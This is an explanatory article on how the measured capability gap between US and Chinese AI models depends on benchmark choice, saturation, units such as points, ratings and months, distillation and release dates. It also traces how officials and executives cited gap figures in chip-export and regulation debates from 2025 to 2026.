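# How saturated benchmarks, distillation and release dates affect the measured gap between US and Chinese AI models

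## What a capability gap between two countries' models is

The capability gap between the United States and China is the difference in what their best AI models can do. These models are computer programs that companies train on vast amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on their own. Nearly all of the most capable ones come from companies in the two countries. Since 2024, the size of the gap and how fast it appeared to shrink have figured in American arguments over chip export controls, regulation and whether the country could risk slowing AI development.

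Published figures for the gap differ a good deal, partly because people disagree and partly because the figures measure different things. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because the percentage compares scores and the number of months compares dates. Converting one into the other requires assumptions that headlines leave out.

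### The best model from each country

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, describes several in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems, each of which gives the model a real software project and a description of a fault to fix. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

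A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of the best American model on those benchmarks, so the choice of prompt could change a score by more than the gap between the two models.

The frontier is the most capable models available at a given date, in the world or in one country. "The US–China gap" normally means the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese model at that date. Which models those are depends on the date and the test. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview as of March 2026. A few weeks later, CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

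Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Users can reach a closed model only through services that its developer controls. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the US–China gap closely resembles the gap between closed and open models, as the research group Epoch AI points out. The two gaps can differ when the best Chinese model is closed, as it was in March 2026. That month, the top American model led the top Chinese model by 39 points on Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and led the top open-weight model by 49, according to Stanford HAI.

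Even between the same two models, the gap depends on the skill tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on such results. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI, which are British and American government institutes, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

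Indexes that average many tests reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to choose the tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions. The Chinese commentator 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. On the new one it ranked twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Rank also falls when rivals release new models, so the change of tests may not explain the whole drop.

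A comparison of each country's best model leaves out price, the number of competitive labs and how widely AI is used, all of which matter to the wider contest. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three leading American labs competing with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan put China's top models several months or more behind, but described a Chinese policy aimed mainly at getting AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, which no benchmark of the best model can measure.

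### Points, ratings and months

People report the gap in three ways. A point gap is the difference between two models' scores on one test, in percentage points. A rating difference is how far apart the two models are on a scale fitted to many users' votes or to scores on many benchmarks. A lag is the length of time by which one country's models trail the other's.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose that on any task, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are three times as high for Alder, an American model, as for Birch, a Chinese one. Suppose also that all the tasks within a test are equally hard, and that the best American model was at Birch's present level ten months ago.

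| | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 99% | 97% | 2 percentage points |
| Hard test | 50% | 25% | 25 percentage points |
| Rating | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 points |
| When the US frontier reached this level | now | ten months ago | 10 months |

The models are the same in every row. On the easy test, Birch fails three times as often as Alder, but their scores, 97% and 99%, look close. The rating row uses CAISI's scale, on which 200 points correspond to roughly a threefold difference in odds.

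CAISI measured the gap in all three units when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of high-school competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 led by 96% to 90% on GPQA Diamond and by 78% to 44% on PortBench. CAISI then placed all the models on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method from exam scoring that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which amounts to more than a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with the older GPT-5. Someone quoting a single test from this evaluation could accurately have reported a gap of 0, 6 or 34 points.

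Ratings do not share a common unit either. The 39 points on Arena are based on which answers users prefer, and the 460 on CAISI's scale are based on which tasks a model can solve. On its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and the best open-weight models from January to May 2026, and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

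Converting a gap in ECI points into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is rising. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Among models without that ability, Epoch AI found a pace of 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points is therefore about 7 months of progress at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. The conversion also requires a rule for when the follower has caught up. Epoch AI put the gap between closed and open models at four months, counting an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap in the same data is six months.

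### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes two ways to measure the gap in months. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level.

Most published figures are backward-looking because they can be calculated from events that have already happened. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. CAISI used a similar method when it matched GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

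If both sides improve at the same steady pace, the two lags are equal. They diverge when the leader improves suddenly. Suppose Alder's developer releases a far stronger model tomorrow. Birch's backward-looking lag stays at ten months, because the date when the American frontier passed Birch's level has not changed, but its forward-looking lag grows at once. Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. When scaling01 measured Kimi K3's backward-looking lag in July, Mythos Preview did not affect the result, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. The lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months on the ECI, but only about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

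By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Extending only Moonshot's record gave about 8.6 months. Both figures count from April, and the March date was less than eight months away when scaling01 was writing in mid-July. Both forecasts are uncertain. Mythos Preview had no published ECI score, so scaling01 had to estimate its level as well as the date Chinese models would reach it.

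Britain's AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, counting back. It warned that this result does not predict whether later open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. The forward-looking lag is the relevant one for a policymaker who wants to know how long a lead will last, but nobody can observe it.

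### Distorted measurements and misread causes

In this debate, a confound is a factor, other than a change in relative capability, that moves the measured gap or misleads people about why it moved. Arguments about Chinese progress often treat these two problems as one.

A measurement confound makes the measured gap wrong. Suppose that a year ago the predecessors of Alder and Birch scored 82% and 60% on the easy test, and that today's models score 99% and 97%. The gap has fallen from 22 points to 2, but the stronger model's odds of success were about three times the weaker model's in both years, so the gap measured in odds has not narrowed.

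A causal confound leads people to explain a correctly measured gap wrongly. Suppose Birch really does perform almost as well as Alder on every test anyone can devise, because its developer trained it on Alder's answers. If Alder's owner then cuts off access to those answers, Birch's progress may stall, and people who attributed that progress to independent research will have expected too much.

A measurement confound is a reason to revise the estimate of today's gap, while a causal confound is a reason to revise only the forecast. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, offers a causal explanation based on conversations with people in the industry. They said an American lab might pay around $10 million for a set of expertly labeled training data with one or two months of exclusivity, after which Chinese labs could buy part of it for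 $1–2 million. If so, Chinese labs are "months behind" more because they have to wait for the data and then train on it than because their research is weaker. The article calls these claims anecdotes and also points to substantial engineering by the Chinese labs themselves.

Measurement confounds can also make Chinese models look weaker than they are. AISI thought its setup probably slightly understated the performance of the open-weight models, because its staff had not tuned the tests to get the best results from those models.

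The disputed factors fall on both sides of this line. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation is a measurement confound, and it shrinks point gaps. User votes are also a confound, since what voters prefer overlaps only partly with what a model can do. The choice of benchmarks is another. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models two months old on the tests that DeepSeek selected, but it matched one eight months old on CAISI's tests. Release dates distort lags when developers hold finished models back, and the direction of the error depends on which country's developers wait longer.

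Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can narrow the real capability gap or make it look smaller than it is. If the student model acquires the teacher's abilities in full, the narrowing is real and distillation only explains how it happened. If the student mostly learns to do well on the kinds of task in popular tests, its scores rise faster than its general ability, and the measured gap understates the real one. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trailed so far on cyber exploits while doing well elsewhere. That would fit a student whose scores overstate its general ability, but the same pattern would appear if the developer had put less work into hacking skills.

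## The gap figures cited in the 2024–2025 policy debates

Much of the American debate in 2025 assumed that Chinese AI models had nearly caught up. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, whose data run to February 2025, includes figures that seemed to support this assumption. It compares the best American and the best Chinese models on four benchmarks and on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena.

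| Test | What it covers | Earlier US lead | Later US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with text and images | 13.5 points (end of 2023) | 8.1 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 31.6 points (end of 2023) | 3.7 points (end of 2024) |
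| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |

The first four rows are point gaps. The Arena row gives the difference between two ratings as a percentage of the lower one. In February 2025 the best American model had a rating of 1,385 and the best Chinese model 1,362, so the 1.70% represents 23 rating points.

The same chapter has a second Arena series, comparing closed and open-weight models, which is easy to mistake for this one. That gap fell from 8.04% to 1.70% over the same period. Both series end on the same number because in February 2025 the best closed model was also the best American one, from Google, and the best open-weight model was also the best Chinese one, from DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Technical Performance* (2025), gives the 1.70% only under the heading about open-weight models. Reading the closed–open series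 as a US–China one credits China with some of Meta's work, because Stanford HAI attributed open-weight models' rapid benchmark gains in 2024 largely to the American company's Llama 3.1.

Stanford HAI listed MMLU and HumanEval among the saturated tests and MMMU among the newer, harder ones. The gap shrank least on MMMU, which suggests that saturation of the older tests explains some of the convergence. Stanford HAI also warned that people often take developers' own scores at face value, although outside testers have sometimes measured lower ones. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a shorter version of the report for policymakers, said that the United States still led in many respects but that competition from China was intensifying.

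When officials and executives put a size on the gap in 2025, though, they mostly started from the models of a single Chinese company.

### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Few people in the West outside the field had heard of the company. By January 27, its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

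Investors worried most about the cost. In December, DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If a model this capable could be trained for so little, AI companies might need fewer chips than the market had assumed. The share price of Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%, and the big American technology companies temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in combined market value.

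In Washington, people took the release of DeepSeek's R1 as evidence about export controls. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Stanford HAI noted that R1 raised doubts about whether the restrictions worked. In testimony to a House committee later that year, Tim Fist discussed whether DeepSeek had been a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He reported that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot more than 800 million times in March.

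Beliefs about the gap before R1 are harder to document. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", said in a mid-2025 Bloomberg Television interview, carried by The Japan Times, that people had thought Chinese models were years behind and then realized they were only months behind. Sacks named nobody who had held the earlier view, and a lead of years does not fit Epoch AI's later measurements, in which the gap never exceeded 14 months. R1 may have corrected an impression more than it marked a sudden change in what Chinese models could do. The benchmark scores also support this reading. Stanford HAI collected them in early January 2025, before R1's release, and the gaps on MMLU and MATH had already almost vanished.

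In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the public should have noticed DeepSeek's V3 instead. He considered V3 the real innovation because of its engineering. R1 added a second stage of training, in which a model practices on problems such as mathematics and coding, and essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could watch it reason, whereas o1 showed them only the final answer.

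Amodei did not find the price surprising either. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, so matching the American models of a year earlier should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been on trend, which fits V3's $5.6 million if the American model cost around $45 million. Amodei put the cost of his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. He did think it important that, for the first time, a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

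### Two estimates from the same week

Sacks put the American lead at three to six months in an interview that week, which Fox News reported in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He reasoned that R1 was about as capable as o1, which had come out about four months earlier. That interval is correct if "o1" means o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released on September 12, 2024. But on December 20, a month before R1, OpenAI had presented o3, which did better than any earlier model on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Sacks was using a backward-looking lag, so his figure did not take o3 into account.

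Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. He compared the training dates of DeepSeek's V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He also reported that Sonnet was still well ahead on many tests. If so, American models must have passed V3's level before Sonnet, and the lag was longer than he stated.

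These estimates differ mainly because Sacks compared the release dates of two reasoning models, while Amodei compared the training dates of two non-reasoning models. Amodei agreed that R1 and o1 performed similarly, but he expected the near-tie to be temporary. He argued that the extra stage of training used for reasoning models was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, which let several companies produce good reasoning models cheaply. He thought this would end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions. Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and he expected American companies to take countermeasures that would slow down the "copycat" models.

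Sacks concluded from the small lead that American companies had grown complacent, should build more data centers, and should stop spending time on diversity initiatives. Amodei used his estimate to argue for tighter chip controls, which he had already advocated before R1 came out.

### Tighter or looser chip controls

Amodei's case for the controls depends less on the lag than on how many chips the next stage of AI will need. He predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have the technology, and China might direct more of it to military uses. If China didn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while.

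He argued that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had plenty of chips. According to reports he could not confirm, it owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American AI company. DeepSeek could have bought some of them legally before the government tightened the rules, some were still legal to buy, and some looked smuggled. He thought smuggling a million chips would be much harder than smuggling tens of thousands. He also wanted the government to ban the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that companies could still sell to China.

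Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the same week, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models. It argued that controls meant to slow China might be speeding it up, because a chip shortage had pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, and that the controls also cost American companies sales. The disagreement depends on whether DeepSeek was really short of chips. Amodei thought it was not much more constrained than its American rivals, so he denied that the controls were the main reason for its inventiveness. A week later, RAND's commentary cited DeepSeek as a reason for smarter controls.

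Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was the most prominent advocate of selling more chips to China. In May 2025 he called export control "a failure", as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. The month before, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion inventory write-down after the US government began to require licenses. Huang later said on a podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" and asked Washington to let American companies compete there. He was talking about chips, according to midian182 of TechSpot in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls China "nanoseconds behind" the US in chips*. The White House had recently put the gap in chips at one to two years.

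In November 2025 Huang used the phrase again, writing in a two-sentence statement posted by Nvidia that China was nanoseconds behind in AI as a whole and that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers". The post gave no basis for the claim. Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, noted that Huang had just failed to persuade the administration to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia has long argued that export controls weaken American influence there and prompt China to build up its own chip industry. On that view, a tiny gap shows that the controls have achieved little. The House select committee on China replied that China had for years been "in Nvidia's backyard", and accused the company of helping a blacklisted Chinese firm.

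Other companies wanted looser rules for sales to third countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that many of them could buy. In March, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House to end the country caps and enlarge the top tier, while keeping China in a tier without access to American AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in May that the caps had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American suppliers. Both companies also wanted to keep chips out of the wrong hands in China. A small US lead supported the companies' case because countries that could not buy American technology might buy Chinese technology instead.

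### The case for fewer AI rules

In its submission to the officials drafting the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It said DeepSeek's R1 was "at best on par with several US models" and was noteworthy more as a gauge of the competition than for its capabilities. OpenAI did not quantify the lead or how fast it was narrowing.

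OpenAI then used the narrow lead to support several requests. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and asked for federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, along with liability protection for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government. It argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden would fall on the American side. It also argued that American developers should be free to train on copyrighted material because Chinese developers would do so whatever the law said. These arguments depend on the lead being small enough for the burden of compliance to matter, though not on a precise figure. OpenAI did not estimate how many weeks or months state laws would delay progress.

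At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked four executives who was winning the AI race and how close China was (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said American models were the best in the world. He said it was very hard to tell how far ahead they were, but that it was "not a huge amount of time". Smith called it a close race that would probably stay close. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD said America was ahead in chips but China was catching up. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers, said America was ahead in infrastructure but worried about permits for large projects. None of them gave a number or referred to a test.

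Cruz next asked how much a European-style system of prior approval would harm the American side. Altman said it would be disastrous, and the others agreed or warned against a patchwork of rules. But Altman also told other senators that a risk-based approach made sense to him and that self-regulation was not enough.

At the time, Republicans in Congress were looking for ways to stop states from passing their own AI laws. At the hearing, Cruz cited as a precedent the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which Congress had passed to keep state laws from fragmenting online commerce, and promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, objected that the speakers had presented China as far more competitive than it was. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians warned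 of around 1960 but that did not exist. He also complained that senators and executives used the race to dismiss every other concern about AI except jobs.

A month later, at an Amazon conference in Washington, Sacks repeated his estimate, saying China was maybe three to six months behind, not "years and years behind". Alper (2025), in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, reported the remark and Sacks's warning that too much regulation could damage American innovation. In January, he had derived the range from R1 and o1 and said that the Chinese were catching up very fast. He gave the same range in June, so either the lead had stopped shrinking or he had not updated the figure. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House then explained that he had meant only AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

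### The government's own comparison

In its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, and reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration stated that America led on AI capabilities but did not say by how much. It combined policies that companies and experts had been presenting as alternatives. The administration told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective, though it also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to verify where exported chips are, and for new controls on components of chip-making machines.

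The plan also gave the government a way to produce its own figures. It instructed CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign systems, and assess "the state of international AI competition". It separately called for checking Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. OpenAI had made a related request in March, asking the government to evaluate American AI against that of competitors.

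CAISI published a first comparison under these orders on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average, contrary to the belief that DeepSeek was cheaper.

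Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, said the results showed that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". He concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A wide gap suited both that message and the administration's plan to export American AI to its allies. Five weeks later Huang posted that China was nanoseconds behind. Neither man gave a lag that anyone could check. Unlike Huang, Lutnick had test results to support his claim, but they covered only DeepSeek, and another Chinese company might have had a better model.

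### The figures in 2026

In the next year's AI Index, Stanford HAI declared that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It based this on the American lead on Arena in March 2026, which was 1,503 to 1,464, or 2.7%. The corresponding part of the chapter, *Technical Performance* (2026), no longer compares the two countries on MMLU, MMMU, MATH and HumanEval, so the conclusion rests only on users' votes.

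The new edition also gives a different figure for February 2025. In the old edition, a Google model led by 23 points, or 1.70%. In the new one, OpenAI's o1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 1,405 to 1,400. That gap of 5 points, or 0.4%, is less than a quarter of the earlier one. Stanford HAI took the new ratings from Arena's historical leaderboard with "style control" on, a setting that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. That correction may account for much of the difference.

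With either starting figure, the American lead grew between February 2025 and March 2026, but Stanford HAI described the US–China gap, then 2.7%, as closed. A few lines earlier in the same list of findings, it said the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened", because the closed models' lead had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The difference in wording makes sense only if the US–China comparison starts from the large American lead of 2023 rather than from February 2025.

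China Daily's record low of around 3% in October 2026 must come from a different measure than Stanford HAI's Arena gap, which was already lower than that in February 2025 according to both editions. Comparing the October figure with the 2.7% from March therefore doesn't show that the gap barely changed over those seven months.

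## Three readings of the narrowing

By late 2026, people who followed these figures held roughly three views. Some thought Chinese models had nearly caught up. Others thought the scores concealed a larger American lead. A third group thought the catch-up was real and that Americans made too much of distillation and flattering benchmarks. Few people held any of these views without qualification, and several analysts conceded part of a view they argued against.

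### The gap has nearly closed

The 3% that China Daily reported came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm. Its analysts put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June, and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, linked the June figure to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking of agentic coding, where a model programs by itself over many steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and the analyst Robert Lea took it as a sign that Z.ai's success "was not a one-off".

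The gap narrowed on several unrelated measures. Stanford HAI based its verdict on the 39-point American lead on Arena, which means that users who pick a winner would pick the American model only about 56% of the time. American and Chinese models had also traded first place several times since early 2025. Stanford HAI found the convergence especially notable because the two countries' labs work under very different conditions.

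Britain's AISI, which tests hacking skills rather than popularity, also found a smaller gap. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The security company Irregular uses a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now does too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

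Kimi K3 was also the best single example for this view. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only a week earlier. Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill scaling01 considered important because it speeds up AI research.

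Customers' behavior points in the same direction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to early October. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Low prices presumably explain some of that use. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Fortune that Chinese models handled around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

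Gul suggests that Chinese companies may each lead in a different area, as ByteDance does in video generation, so people may be wrong to wait for one Chinese model to win on every measure.

Some who hold this view still see a gap. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put it at two to three months, about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government-affiliated research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but saw weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use. Kanitkar thought American models were still better at the most complex tasks.

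### The scores hide a larger American lead

The White House set out a version of this view on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies sell products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" for far less money (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

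Eight days later, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did much better on DeepSeek's chosen tests than on CAISI's, which fits the claim about select benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. In July, it found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

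Håvard Ihle, who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, in *How far behind are open models* (2026). For each benchmark, he set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models made little difference from mid-2024 onward.

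Ihle infers that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or tune their models to the tests. He also suspects, though he labels this speculation, that the gap on real work is larger still. His reasons are that even private benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, which developers also like to train on, and that the large American labs have more business customers whose feedback can improve their models on other kinds of work.

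Short tasks may also hide part of the American lead. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier. In a complete attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. Clark, who has a stake in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, connected this to a general lack of robustness in open-weight models. He praised Kimi K3's scores but thought its brittleness suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to benchmarks at the expense of other abilities.

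scaling01 reached a similar conclusion by looking at what Moonshot had left out. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 also objected to the Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, because agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight.

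Even a lag of about five months on the ECI seemed too small to scaling01, for reasons that no benchmark score includes:

- Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, perhaps almost twice as many as Opus 4.8, and needs more reasoning to reach an answer than American models do.
- American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month.
- OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back stronger models, because they did not know how the government would treat the release of models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

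If the companies had released those models by July, scaling01 argued, nobody would have been talking about a Chinese catch-up.

### The catch-up is real and the confounds are oversold

The day after the White House memorandum, Lebovic (2026) tried to refute its claim about performance in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. His test asks a model to find and exploit ten security flaws that his team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws are not public, so a developer could hardly have trained on the answers. GLM 5.1, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. Lebovic accepted that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.1 and that American labs still held the frontier, but he objected to the idea that a distilled model can never outperform the model it was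 distilled from. He also thinks GLM 5.1's ability to exploit such flaws is just as real even if the allegation of copying is true.

Others who hold this view focus on how developers now train their best models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from this stage, and that a teacher's outputs contribute little to it because the model has to learn from its own attempts. A teacher can still help at the start, because a model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce. Developers therefore first show it worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

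Millidge thinks Chinese labs could manage without that help. A model can generate many answers and train on its own best ones, though this takes some extra computing power. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model without worked solutions, although the result was less polished. Labs could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, much as American labs do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. Millidge calls the American practice distilling from humans, and suspects that Chinese labs copy from models mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble.

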